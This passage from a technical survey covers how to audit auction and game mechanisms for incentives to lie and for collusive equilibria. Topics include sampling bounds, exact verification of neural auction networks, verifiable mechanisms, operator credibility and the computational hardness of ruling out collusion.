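With $n$ agents, about $n/\varepsilon$ runs of the mechanism, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to detect a rule that is ε-far from satisfying the condition. For ten agents and an ε of 0.01, that is around a thousand runs. Milionis and Pires prove that no test can do much better, even one that chooses each query based on earlier answers. If each agent has two possible bids, finding a single violation among all combinations takes on the order of $2^n$ runs.

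The ε in this result is the share of bid combinations whose outcomes would have to change to make the rule truthful. It does not measure how much money an agent could gain by lying, and it gives likely and unlikely combinations equal weight. The basic test covers only who receives what. Milionis and Pires give further tests that also check payments, one of which needs few runs of the mechanism but may need exponential computing time.

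### Missing the best lie

The sampling bound assumes that the auditor finds the best lie on the sample. Balcan and colleagues suggest two ways to choose a finite list of lies that includes one nearly as good. The first adds lies until every possible lie behaves much like one already on the list. This list can be very long. For a dimension of 1, 71,000 samples and an accuracy of 0.05, their upper bound on its length is about $10^{15}$. The second tests an evenly spaced grid of types and reports, which is much simpler but can miss gains that occur only in a narrow range of types or reports.

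Testing only a grid of bids can underestimate the gain from lying in an auction, because a bidder's payoff can jump when its bid passes the highest rival bid and it goes from losing to winning. Balcan and colleagues give the example of an agent whose value is 1 and a grid of five bids (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). If the four sampled rival bids are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best lie on the grid gains 0.25, while the best lie overall gains almost 0.3. If the rival bids instead fall between 0.775 and 0.85, a bid just above 0.85 gains nearly 0.15, but every bid on the grid earns 0, so the auction looks truthful.

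Their guarantee for grids therefore requires that types are not too concentrated, so that few jumps fall between neighbouring grid points. Real bids might violate this requirement if many agents run on the same model and round to the same numbers. The guarantee also weakens quickly as auctions get more complicated. For a single item, the error bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of bidders. When bidders can bid on any bundle of $\ell$ items, it contains a factor of $(n+1)^{2\ell}$, which is about 1.8 million for ten bidders and three items. The auditor would then need more than $10^{12}$ samples for the bound to be informative, although the actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

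With many items, a fine grid contains too many reports to check. A thousand possible bids on each of ten items make $10^{30}$ reports. Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions therefore search by gradient ascent. They start from a random false report, repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff, and keep the best result from several starts. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on several published networks. The table shows a bidder's average gain from lying over 10,000 samples, in auctions with three bidders, ten items and each value between 0 and 1.

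| Network | Original search | Improved search |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

RegretFormer's gain from lying was about seventy times larger than its original search had found. That search used a single starting point, whereas RegretNet's used a thousand. The error matters because RegretFormer also had the highest reported revenue of the three, a figure that assumes honest bids. Drawing a million samples instead of 10,000 would not have corrected the error, since the search missed more profitable lies on each sample.

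These figures also use a different average from the one in the sampling bound. You et al. let the bidder choose its best lie separately for each sample, as if it knew the other bids, and then average the gains. In the sampling bound, the bidder must use one lie for all the samples, which can only lower the estimate. An auditor should report which average it used.

### Can a better search give an upper bound?

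One way to detect a weak search is to find the best lie about each item separately while reporting the others truthfully. The largest gain from these lies is a lower bound on the true gain, and finding it takes 10,000 trials per bidder and sample rather than $10^{30}$. For ALGnet, this lower bound was 0.00217, more than the 0.00156 that the original search had found.

The improved search of You and colleagues uses these single-item lies as starting points, combines them into one report and, for difficult networks, adds random variations. In auctions with five bidders and ten items, it matched a brute-force gradient search on ALGnet in 1.2 hours instead of 217. But it does not give an upper bound on the gain. In two-item auctions, where they could compare it with an exhaustive search, it found gains of 0.00071 and 0.00038 when the best were 0.00072 and 0.00039. Those shortfalls are tiny, but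 the search depends on its settings. It needed 240 additional random starting points for RegretFormer and none for the other two networks in the table. Nobody has searched RegretFormer's ten-item auction exhaustively, so the true gain there could be above 0.366.

You et al. also add up the gains from the single-item lies. In the two-item auctions, the sum was never below the exhaustive result, but they warn that it is not a strict upper bound. An auction could, for example, pay a rebate of 1 to any bidder who understates its value for both of two items, and otherwise charge prices that make truthful bidding optimal. Lying about either item alone would gain nothing, so the sum would be 0, but lying about both would gain nearly 1.

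Dube recognises the problem and proposes a two-step correction. The auditor first scores each sample with a method that does not underestimate the gain, then applies a statistical bound that errs on the high side. Dube accepts either an exact calculation or a search from well-chosen starting points for the first step, and concludes that the final figure can only be too high. That is true of the exact calculation but not of the search, which returns the gain from a lie it has found and may miss a better one. No statistical correction in the second step can correct for a lie that the first step missed.

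An auditor can get a true upper bound on the gain from lying when the agent has few enough possible actions to test them all. The structure of some mechanisms makes this search unnecessary. For auctions of advertising positions on a page, *Envy, Regret, and Social Welfare Loss* measures how much each advertiser would prefer another's position at the price the other pays. For a large class of pricing rules, this envy is at least as large as the gain from lying, and an auditor can calculate it from one run of the auction. For learned auctions, the exact calculation Dube mentions requires a proof about the network. Without one of these methods, a certificate can accurately state only that a specified search found no lie worth more than a given amount.

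### A certificate tied to a version

An estimate for one set of agents may not hold after an update. Dube therefore proposes a certificate that lists the mechanism, a hash identifying the exact version of every agent, the bound on the gain from lying, the probability of error δ, and the number of samples. The bound applies to a principal's gain from lying to its agent, which Dube calls within-range regret because it counts only actions within the range that reports can produce. In 60,000 randomly generated games, within-range regret was smaller than the agent's full regret in 58% of cases and zero in 20%, so an auditor who measured full regret would often overstate the principal's incentive to lie.

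Issuing a new certificate after every small update would be expensive, so Dube gives a rule for when to test again. Let Δ be the largest change that an update makes to any agent's action, over all possible reports. Suppose also that changing the agents' actions never changes a payoff by more than $L$ times the total size of the changes. The new gain $G'$ then satisfies

$$G' \le G + 2Ln\Delta,$$

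where $G$ is the old gain. The factor of 2 is there because both the honest payoff and the payoff from the best lie can move. The auditor publishes its estimate plus a slack $s$, adds up the drift from successive updates, and tests again before $2Ln$ times the total exceeds $s$. With $L = 1$, ten agents and a slack of 0.02, the limit on total drift is 0.02/20, or 0.001. If bids run from 0 to 300 and payoffs are on the same scale, that is a change of 0.3 in any bid.

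Each certificate also has a chance of being wrong. A total drift of 0.01 would require up to eleven certificates, and if each had 95% confidence, the guaranteed probability that all of them are correct would fall to 45%. Setting each certificate's δ to 0.0045 restores 95% overall and raises the rough sample size only from 2,500 to about 3,500.

The assumption about payoffs is more serious, because auctions generally violate it. If a rival bids 100, an agent with a value of 200 that raises its bid from 99.9 to 100.1 goes from earning nothing to earning 99.9, so the assumption fails for any reasonable $L$. Averaging over rivals whose bids are well spread out can smooth the jump, but an auditor who relied on this would have to establish a value of $L$ for that market. The auditor would also need to know the largest change over all reports, which for an agent that takes prompts requires another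 search over a huge space.

The version entry also raises a practical problem. Dube accessed most of the 25 models through names that providers can point to a new version at any time, so an outside auditor might not learn that the certified agent has changed. Certificates of this kind therefore require providers to offer fixed versions or announce updates. Dube treats a silent update as an uncertified change to the mechanism.

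### What the test of 25 models measured

In the experiment with the hidden bid cap, Dube measured within-range regret for each model by averaging the principal's largest gain across five true values from 100 to 300. The averages ranged from 2.2 to 5.8. Seventeen models averaged exactly 5.79, and their principals did best by overstating their values by a factor of 1.76 on average. For those models the gain rose from 0.12 for a principal with a value of 100 to 14.40 for one with a value of 300, because the cap cut larger bids by more.

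The seventeen models all scored 5.79 because they bid half the stated value, up to a maximum of 300. Bidding half is optimal without the cap, and once a model does so, the cap determines its score. A few lines of code that halved the stated value would also have scored 5.79. Lower scores don't indicate more trustworthy models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 2.24, and Dube attributes the smaller models' low scores to imprecise bidding.

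The experiment shows that a constraint on an agent's output can give its principal a reason to lie even when the agent does its best for that principal. Dube confirmed this with five of the models in a second-price auction, where honesty would have been optimal without the cap. Principals still gained by overstating their values, by a factor of 1.54 on average. When Dube told these models the formula for the cap in the first-price auction, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 corrected for it almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected, which left their principals with more to gain from lying than before.

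How far this applies to safety training is unclear. Dube chose the cap, applied it after each model had answered, and designed it so that stating a higher value could largely undo it. Safety training changes how the model itself responds, and those changes need not follow a simple rule that a user can reverse. A user may sometimes get a better result by misdescribing a request, but the experiment did not test requests that models had been trained to refuse or moderate. Dube calls the cap a stylised illustration and lists measuring models' own refusals as an open problem.

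The experiment also tested only part of the sampling method. Dube knew the rival's distribution and so could calculate expected payoffs exactly, without a margin for sampling error. Dube used the 625 model calls to find out how the agents responded to different reports. In a separate simulation, the sampling estimate's error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as the theory predicts.

### Tests in live advertising auctions

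Advertisers and auction platforms faced a similar problem before language models bid in auctions. Websites sell advertising space through huge numbers of automated auctions, and a buyer usually cannot see the code that sets the price. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) showed how a buyer can test the rules by systematically changing its own bids. The buyer can test whether honest bidding is best within a single auction, and whether the seller uses current bids to set future reserve prices, the lowest prices it will accept. If the seller does, an honest high bid can cost the buyer money later, even in a second-price auction.

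Simple experiments can give the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of a buyer's bids are 10 and 40% are 30, and the seller picks the reserve price that would earn the most from that buyer alone. A reserve of 10 earns 10 because the item always sells, while a reserve of 30 earns 12 on average, so the seller chooses 30. Now the buyer adds 5 to every bid as a test. A reserve of 15 earns 15 and a reserve of 35 earns 14 on average, so the reserve falls to 15. The buyer might conclude that higher bids do not raise its future prices. Multiplying every bid by 1.5 avoids this problem because the best reserve rises in proportion, from 30 to 45.

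The result also depends on how the buyer divides its bids between test and control groups. For example, if the seller sets a separate reserve for each website and the buyer raises a random half of its bids on every site, each reserve reflects both halves, so comparing them can't show how bids affect the reserve. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, add that a seller's other business rules can hide the effect by limiting how far the reserve moves. They still found, in experiments with real auction data, that a buyer could detect the practice at a reasonable cost. *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) presents further tests of whether honest bidding is optimal both in each auction and over time.

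Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, addressed the choice of which lies to test. In each round, their buyer enters $n$ auctions and divides them into blocks. It bids its true value in one block and a different alternative in each of the others. For every possible bid, the algorithm keeps an estimate of the payoff and adds a bonus that is larger for bids it has tried less often. It then tries the bids with the highest totals. Most of the testing therefore goes to bids that could still turn out to be the best lie. With $|B|$ possible bids and $T$ rounds, the error in the estimated gain shrinks at the rate

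$$\frac{|B|}{T}\left(\frac{\ln T}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}\right).$$

This rate applies to a buyer who knows its own value. It is harder for a platform to estimate the largest gain over all possible values, and the platform's error bound grows with the square of the number of bids. Feng and colleagues tested both versions in simulated auctions for five advertising positions, with twenty rivals and a thousand possible bids. With 1,024 auctions per round, the buyer did best with eight blocks and the platform with four. Many more blocks covered more bids in each round, but each block then had too few auctions for a reliable average.

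Auction operators have an easier task because they can rerun recorded auctions with different bids. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) introduced a measure that an operator can compute from these simulations without solving a complicated optimisation problem, and applied it to data from a major ad exchange and a major search engine.

The same approach could work for AI agents that bid a single number in many similar auctions. Negotiations are harder because each may be different and the possible messages are far more varied. The method of Feng and colleagues also assumes that every auction in the test comes from the same unknown distribution. Rivals that learn from experience would violate that assumption. They might also respond to the test bids, in which case the measured gain would partly reflect the test itself.

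## Proving a bound on the gain from lying

To show that no agent gains more than a certain amount by lying, an auditor needs an argument that covers every lie, including those no search has tried. How hard that argument is to find depends largely on the mechanism's design.

### Why choosing from a menu makes lying useless

Suppose a rival has bid 130 in a second-price auction. The agent then faces a menu of two options, getting nothing at a price of 0 or getting the task at a price of 130. The auction gives it whichever option would be better for an agent whose true value equaled the value it reported.

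| Agent's true value | Payoff from nothing | Payoff from the task at 130 | Result of an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 70 | the task |
| 100 | 0 | −30 | nothing |

Suppose the highest rival bid in a second-price auction is 130. An agent that values the task at 200 pays 130 if it reports anything above 130, and it loses a gain of 70 if it reports anything below. An agent that values the task at 100 can change its outcome only by reporting above 130 and buying the task at a loss of 30. Neither agent can gain by lying, and the same argument works for any rival bid. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the first agent can report 131 instead of 200 and pay 69 less for the same task.

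Kang and Parkes (2006), in *Passive Verification of the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms in Open Environments*, state the general rule. Let $v_i(a)$ be the value that agent $i$ reports for outcome $a$, and $p_i(a, r_{-i})$ the price it would pay when the others report $r_{-i}$. A mechanism is exactly dominant-strategy incentive compatible if and only if these prices never depend on the agent's own report and the mechanism always picks an outcome that maximizes

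$$v_i(a) - p_i(a, r_{-i})$$

among the outcomes that some report by the agent could produce.

Designers can use this rule to make a neural network truthful before they train it. The network produces a menu without using the bidder's own report, and the bidder receives the option that is best for it. Training can then change the revenue without giving the bidder a reason to lie. *BundleFlow* (2025) does this for a single bidder and up to 150 items, including items worth more together than apart.

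With several bidders, the menus can conflict. If two bidders each see the same item priced at 100 and value it at 200, both will choose it. *GemNet* (2024) adjusts the menus so that the bidders' best choices never overlap. It covers bidders who want only one item, or who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. A bidder who needs two items together could not state its true values in such an auction. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists a mismatch with the assumed setting as a typical way for built-in truthfulness to fail.

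### Proofs that a computer can check

Some useful mechanisms are truthful for reasons that are far from obvious. Barthe and colleagues wrote a formal proof for one of these, a method by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian that turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a mechanism that is truthful in the Bayesian sense.

The method handles each agent separately. It draws a group of random types from the population and mixes the agent's reported type in with them. It then draws a second group of the same size, and treats the first group as buyers and the second as goods. A good's value to a buyer is the buyer's expected payoff from reporting the good's type to the algorithm. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which generalizes the second-price auction, matches buyers to goods and sets the payments. The algorithm then receives the type matched to the agent instead of the agent's report.

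The proof that honesty is optimal first shows that the matched types follow the same distribution as the original types. Each agent can therefore treat the other inputs to the algorithm as random draws, so the values in the matching auction are correct. Because that auction is truthful, an agent cannot get a better match by lying.

Barthe and colleagues put this into a form that a computer could check by treating truthfulness as a comparison between two runs of one program. The agent reports honestly in one run and arbitrarily in the other, and the proof must show that the honest payoff is at least as large. The researchers wrote the mechanism as an annotated program, and a tool generated conditions that together imply truthfulness. Automatic solvers proved most of these conditions, but they proved a handful of difficult steps themselves with interactive proof software. The result applies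 to any underlying algorithm and any number of agents.

Finding such a proof may take original research, and an earlier version of the work notes that there may be no algorithm that can decide whether a given incentive property holds. But the designer needs to find the proof only once, and every agent can then check it automatically. The agents need to trust the proof checker, a fairly small program that independent developers can write.

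They also need to know that the proof applies to the mechanism they are using. This proof covers an idealized version that uses the goods' exact expected values. A practical version might have to estimate those values from samples, and its designer would then need a further argument to bound the effect of the estimation errors.

### RegretNet and exact verification

A designer who trains a neural network usually has no explanation of why it should be truthful. RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced, takes everyone's bids and outputs each bidder's payment and its chance of winning each item. Training adjusts the network to minimize

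$$-\sum_i p_i + \sum_i \lambda_i \hat{R}_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \hat{R}_i\Big)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is bidder $i$'s payment and $\hat{R}_i$ is the largest gain from lying that a gradient search has found. The weights $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ increase during training, which makes those gains more costly relative to revenue. Nothing forces the gains to reach zero, and there is no penalty for profitable lies that the search misses.

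Curry, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, replaced the search with an exact calculation after training. Most of the network consists of units that take a weighted sum $x$ of their inputs and output $y = \max(0, x)$. If $x$ must lie between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, one on-off variable δ and four linear constraints describe the unit exactly:

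$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\delta, \qquad y \le x - l(1-\delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

Setting δ to 1 forces $y$ to equal $x$, and setting it to 0 forces $y$ to equal 0. Once every unit is in this form, an integer-programming solver can search for the bid that gives one bidder the highest payoff while the other bids stay fixed. The solver divides the possibilities into branches, calculates an upper limit on the payoff in each, and discards any branch that cannot beat the best bid found so far. When no branches remain, it has proved that no lie gives a higher payoff than the best bid found. A layer of 128 units has up to $2^{128}$ on-off patterns, so the method is practical only if the solver can discard nearly all of them in large groups.

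To make this work, Curry and colleagues had to replace two smooth functions in RegretNet with piecewise-linear ones. RegretNet's design also guarantees that an honest bidder never pays more than its winnings are worth. Enforcing this involves multiplying unknowns, so some versions used a penalty in training instead. Honest bidders then overpaid in about 5% of cases, by very small amounts.

The networks for two-item auctions had one or two hidden layers of 128 units. The table shows results for several versions of these networks, and for one network in each larger auction. Every bidder valued each item between 0 and 1.

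| Auction | Average proven gain from lying | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.004 to 0.019 | 0.03 to 26 seconds |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.011 to 0.017 | 2.5 to 17 seconds |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 0.021 | 5 seconds |
| 2 bidders, 3 items | 0.034 | 161 seconds |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | 0.024 | 72 seconds |

In the two-item auctions with one or two bidders, gradient search found only 53% to 84% of the proven gain on average. The networks' revenue also showed that they were not truthful. With one bidder and two items, they appeared to earn between 0.57 and 0.59 if bidders were honest, more than the average of 0.55 that the best possible truthful auction earns.

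Each proof covers every bid one bidder could make, but only for one combination of true values. To bound the average gain across a market, an auditor still has to sample combinations. The auditor can use these proofs as the exact calculation that Dube recommends for scoring each sampled combination.

### Proofs that cover every combination of bids

For a single item, an auditor can avoid sampling by proving that a rule meets Myerson's condition, which is that a winning bidder can never lose by raising its bid. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, use integer programs to search for violations. For each pair of bidders, a program searches all possible bids for a case in which the first wins, raises its bid and loses to the second. Other programs search for cases in which the higher bid leaves the item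 unsold. If none of them finds a violation, and the winner pays the lowest bid with which it would still have won, the rule is exactly truthful for every combination of bids.

These networks had two layers of 20 units and handled two to five bidders. Guo and colleagues trained them to imitate a rule whose revenue no truthful auction of this type can exceed, but which usually violates Myerson's condition. A small network cannot reproduce the fine details that cause the violations, so it often learns a truthful approximation. On most of the distributions they tried, the first network they trained for two bidders passed, and at least six in ten networks passed for three to five bidders.

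When a network fails, the violations can serve as extra training examples. If that is not enough, the auction can solve more integer programs each time it runs, after the bids arrive, to find the highest bid at which the apparent winner would have lost. It sells the item only if the actual bid is higher than that, and charges at least that much. This makes any such network truthful, though the item may sometimes go unsold.

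With five bidders, the verified networks earned on average 0.87% less than the upper bound. A version of RegretNet held to the same standard of exact truthfulness fell short by 2.8%, slightly more than the 2.4% shortfall of a much simpler second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price.

Guo and colleagues also suggest verifying existing mechanisms by training a small network to imitate them and then checking the network. This could badly mislead an auditor, because in their experiments the imitation was often truthful when the original was not. The method is a good way to replace a mechanism, but a proof about the imitation does not guarantee anything about the original.

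Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, note that formal verification is still difficult for larger networks, and instead examine the internal workings of CITransNet, a transformer-based auction network. They break its internal activity into 512 features, strengthen or weaken individual features, and measure the effect on revenue, payments and the gain from lying. This may help a designer find the source of an incentive to lie. But they measure the gain by numerical search, which cannot prove that the gain is small.

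### Mechanisms simple enough to check

Another approach is to accept only mechanisms written in a form that an auditor can always check quickly. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, tried this for placing a public facility along a street, where each agent reports its location and wants the facility as close as possible.

Suppose three agents are at 0, 30 and 90. A mechanism that takes the average of their reports puts the facility at 40, but the agent at 90 can move it to 90 by claiming to be at 240. If the mechanism takes the median, the facility goes to 30. The agent at 90 can't bring it closer, because any report of 30 or more leaves the median unchanged and any report below 30 moves the facility further away.

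Brânzei and Procaccia write each mechanism as a decision tree. Each branching point compares two reported locations, and each endpoint gives the facility's position as a weighted average of the reports. For each agent and pair of endpoints, the auditor checks whether the agent could get closer to the facility by lying to move the outcome from one endpoint to the other. Each check is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. The auditor also checks lies that change the reports but not the endpoint. For the median of three agents, the tree has six endpoints and checking it takes 432 small linear programs. In general, the time is polynomial in the number of agents and the size of the tree.

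The drawback is that good mechanisms may need very large trees. The median minimizes the total distance to the facility, but its tree grows exponentially with the number of agents. A tree of polynomial size must have some path that compares the locations of only about $\log n$ of the $n$ agents. Brânzei and Procaccia prove that the total distance under any truthful tree of this size can be on the order of $n/\log n$ times the minimum.

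Randomization removes almost all of this loss. For example, a mechanism can pick a few agents at random and use their median, which needs only a small tree. For any fixed margin, such as 1%, some randomized mechanism of polynomial size keeps the expected total distance within that margin of the minimum. An auditor can still check this mechanism efficiently, because every tree it might pick is truthful on its own. Brânzei and Procaccia doubt that an efficient check exists for the weaker requirement that lying does not help on average over the mechanism's random choices.

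### When the auditor cannot see the rules

All of these proofs require access to the mechanism's code. Kang and Parkes propose a verifier that sees only reports, outcomes and payments, and can block an outcome that proves the mechanism untruthful. Their example is an auction with two bidders and two identical items. The table shows four rounds in which a bidder's rival reported a value of 4 for one item and 9 for both.

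| Round | Reported value for one item | Reported value for both | Items won | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

In round 4 the bidder pays 10 for items that it values at 10, so it gains nothing. If it had copied the report from round 2, it would have won one item for 5 and gained 0.5. The verifier therefore rejects the mechanism. The rejection is correct even if all the recorded reports were lies, because a bidder whose true values were 5.5 and 10 would gain by misreporting them.

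Approving a mechanism is much slower than rejecting one, since the verifier has to see every combination of reports. A mechanism that secretly paid a bonus for one particular report would go undetected until somebody submitted that report. With ten bidders and ten types each, a bidder can face up to a billion combinations of rival reports. Kang and Parkes reduce this number by requiring each price to depend on only a few of the other bidders. If each price depends on two other bidders, about a hundred combinations remain. The method also assumes that the mechanism is deterministic, never changes and treats all bidders alike.

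A designer may have good reasons to keep the rules secret. A minimum price, for example, can reveal the seller's costs. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how a designer can commit to a hidden mechanism and run it while the agents verify its incentive properties and outcomes. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic protocols that convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A seller with one buyer could commit to a secret price before the buyer reports a value, then prove that the sale followed that price. The buyer would know that its report could not change the price, even without knowing the price in advance. For a complicated mechanism, though, the designer must still find a proof of truthfulness before the protocol can hide that proof.

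### When the operator breaks the rules

A proof about the written rules does not show that the operator follows them. Suppose two agents bid 200 and 150 in a second-price auction. The operator could invent a third bid of 199 and charge the winner 199 instead of 150. If the bids are sealed, the winner cannot tell. An agent that expects this has a reason to bid below its value, even though bidding its value is optimal under the published rules.

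Economists call an auction credible if the operator cannot profit from deviations that no single bidder could detect. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li proved that no single-item, sealed-bid auction with one round of bids can be credible, truthful and revenue-maximizing at once. A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows its own bid and therefore what it should pay, but the auction is not truthful.

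*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to markets in which agents compete for shared capacity, such as cloud services that use the same network link. Under certain conditions on the capacity limits and the agents' values, a mechanism with one round of sealed bids can have any two of the three properties but not all three. An ascending auction, for instance, can be credible and truthful but does not maximize revenue.

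In simulated markets, an operator that slightly altered a price raised its revenue by at most 0.02% of the total value the market created, while one that invented bids raised it by 0.9% to 2.2%. Neither tactic reduced the total value, so the operator's gain came entirely from the agents.

One remedy is for the operator to broadcast the bids, or to commit to them cryptographically and reveal them later. In tests by Lovén and colleagues, the agents' checks caught altered records but accepted invented bids once the researchers removed a check against a list of registered participants. Another remedy is to keep the agents' payments away from the operator so it has no reason to inflate them, but even a small ownership stake can restore the motive. Under either remedy, a supplier can still raise the price of what it sells by understating its capacity.

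## Ruling out every deceptive or collusive equilibrium

A proof that honesty is optimal does not rule out dishonest equilibria. In the collusive deal described earlier for the second-price auction, an agent with a value of 200 bids honestly and pays nothing because its rival, with a value of 150, bids 0. The rival could win only by bidding above 200, and would then pay 200 for a task worth 150 to it. Neither agent gains by changing its bid, so the deal is a Nash equilibrium of a truthful auction. In another equilibrium, the first agent bids 0 and the second bids 250, so the agent that values the task less wins it and pays nothing.

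To show that no equilibrium is collusive, an auditor has to cover all of them, whereas one example is enough to show that some equilibrium is. With a full payoff table, the auditor can quickly check whether a known profile is an equilibrium, but questions about all the equilibria are hard even with the table.

Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved this for several questions that matter to an audit:

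- **Does some equilibrium give every agent at least a certain payoff?** If that payoff is well above the competitive level, the equilibrium may be collusive.
- **Does some equilibrium include certain actions?** If those actions are false reports, the question is whether lying can be part of an equilibrium.
- **Is there only one equilibrium?** An auditor who knows of an honest equilibrium could rule out all others by showing that it is unique.

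All three are NP-hard. With two agents, the first two are NP-complete and the third is coNP-complete. A "yes" to either of the first two then has a short proof, which lists the actions each agent plays with positive probability, called its support. In an equilibrium, every action in an agent's support must give it the same expected payoff, and no other action may give it more. With two agents, these conditions are linear once the supports are fixed, so an auditor can quickly find probabilities that satisfy them or show that there are none. A whistleblower could therefore prove that a collusive equilibrium exists by handing over two lists of actions. No known method gives a comparably short proof for every game that has no such equilibrium.

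### A game that hides a collusive equilibrium

In *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm turn any logical formula into a game between two agents with identical roles. Each agent picks a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause of the formula, or a fallback action $f$. The table shows what an agent earns, where $n$ is the number of variables in the formula and η is a small positive number.

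| Agent picks | Rival picks a literal | Rival picks a variable or clause | Rival picks $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a literal | $n-1$, or $n-4$ if the two literals contradict each other | $n-4$ | 0 |
| a variable | $n$, or 0 if the rival's literal uses that variable | $n-4$ | 0 |
| a clause | $n$, or 0 if the clause contains the rival's literal | $n-4$ | 0 |
| $f$ | $n-1$ | $n-1$ | η |

It is always an equilibrium for both agents to pick $f$, because anything else earns 0 against $f$. Each agent then gets only η.

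A better equilibrium may exist, depending on the formula. Take the three-clause formula from the earlier example,

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3),$$

which the string 101 satisfies. Suppose each agent picks $x_1$, $\lnot x_2$ and $x_3$ with probability 1/3 each. Their literals never contradict each other, so both earn $n - 1 = 2$. An agent that switches to a contradictory literal, such as $x_2$, earns −1 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1. A variable earns 0 a third of the time and 3 otherwise, which averages 2. A clause also averages at most 2, because each clause contains at least one of the rival's three literals. The fallback earns 2. No switch is profitable, so this is an equilibrium.

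The string 111 makes the third clause false. If the agents tried the same scheme with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, either one could switch to the third clause, which contains none of those literals, and earn 3 every time. The scheme therefore works only for strings that satisfy every clause. The variable actions keep the agents from leaving a variable out, because if the rival picked $x_2$ or $\lnot x_2$ less than a third of the time in total, an agent could earn more than 2 by picking the variable $x_2$.

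The game for this formula has 13 actions per agent and exactly three equilibria: one for each of the satisfying strings 101 and 010, and one in which both agents pick $f$. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the game has no others. Adding the clauses $(x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$ and $(\lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$ makes the formula unsatisfiable, and only the equilibrium at $f$ remains.

If $f$ represents competitive pricing and the literals represent the details of a scheme for dividing up a market, a collusive equilibrium exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast test for collusive equilibria would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability. The same payoffs could describe harmless cooperation, so calling the equilibrium collusive requires facts from outside the game, but deciding whether it exists is equally hard under either interpretation.

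Unless P = NP, no efficient method can even estimate the highest total equilibrium payoff to within a fixed factor. That payoff is $2n-2$ if the formula is satisfiable and 2η if it is not, and η can be arbitrarily small. Gilboa and Zemel's construction is not enough to prove this, because its payoffs in the two cases differ by only a small fraction. Counting the equilibria is #P-hard, because the game has one more equilibrium than the formula has satisfying strings.

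For small games, an auditor can try every pair of supports. With 13 actions per agent there are about 67 million pairs, each requiring one linear program. With 100 actions there are about $10^{60}$. Methods of this kind are often fast in practice at finding one equilibrium, as Conitzer and Sandholm note, but an auditor who wants to rule out collusion has to check every equilibrium.

### Three or more agents

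With three agents, an action's payoff depends on products of the two rivals' probabilities, so fixing the supports leaves quadratic equations instead of linear ones. The questions about equilibria then typically become complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class includes all of NP and lies within PSPACE.

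Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, show the connection with a three-agent zero-sum game. They start with equations of the form $q_k(x, y) = 0$, where every term multiplies an $x$ variable by a $y$ variable. The second agent's probabilities serve as $x$ and the third agent's as $y$. The first agent picks an equation $k$ and a sign and receives $\pm 2q_k(x,y)$, while the other two each pay half of that.

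If $x$ and $y$ solve every equation, the first agent earns 0 whatever it picks. If it picks uniformly at random among all the equations and signs, the gains and losses cancel and the others earn 0 whatever they do, so this is an equilibrium. If the equations have no solution, the first agent can always find an equation and a sign that earn it more than 0, so no equilibrium gives everyone 0. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists in which everyone earns 0 is therefore as hard as deciding whether the equations have a solution.

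*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists many questions about equilibria with special properties that are ∃ℝ-complete even with only three agents. An auditor mainly loses the short evidence that was available with two agents. With three, equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so a whistleblower might be unable to write down the exact profile. Unless ∃ℝ equals NP, no kind of short, easily checked evidence works for every three-agent game that has a collusive equilibrium.

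### Agents that interact repeatedly

Repeated play can create collusive equilibria that an auditor would miss by examining only a single round. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or low price every day. They earn 6 each if both prices are high and 2 each if both are low. A seller that undercuts a high price earns 10 and leaves its rival with 0. In a single day, the only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price. But if the sellers see each other's prices and care about their long-run average profit, it is also an equilibrium for each to charge the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price forever after. A seller that undercuts earns 10 once and at most 2 a day from then on, so its average falls from 6 to at most 2.

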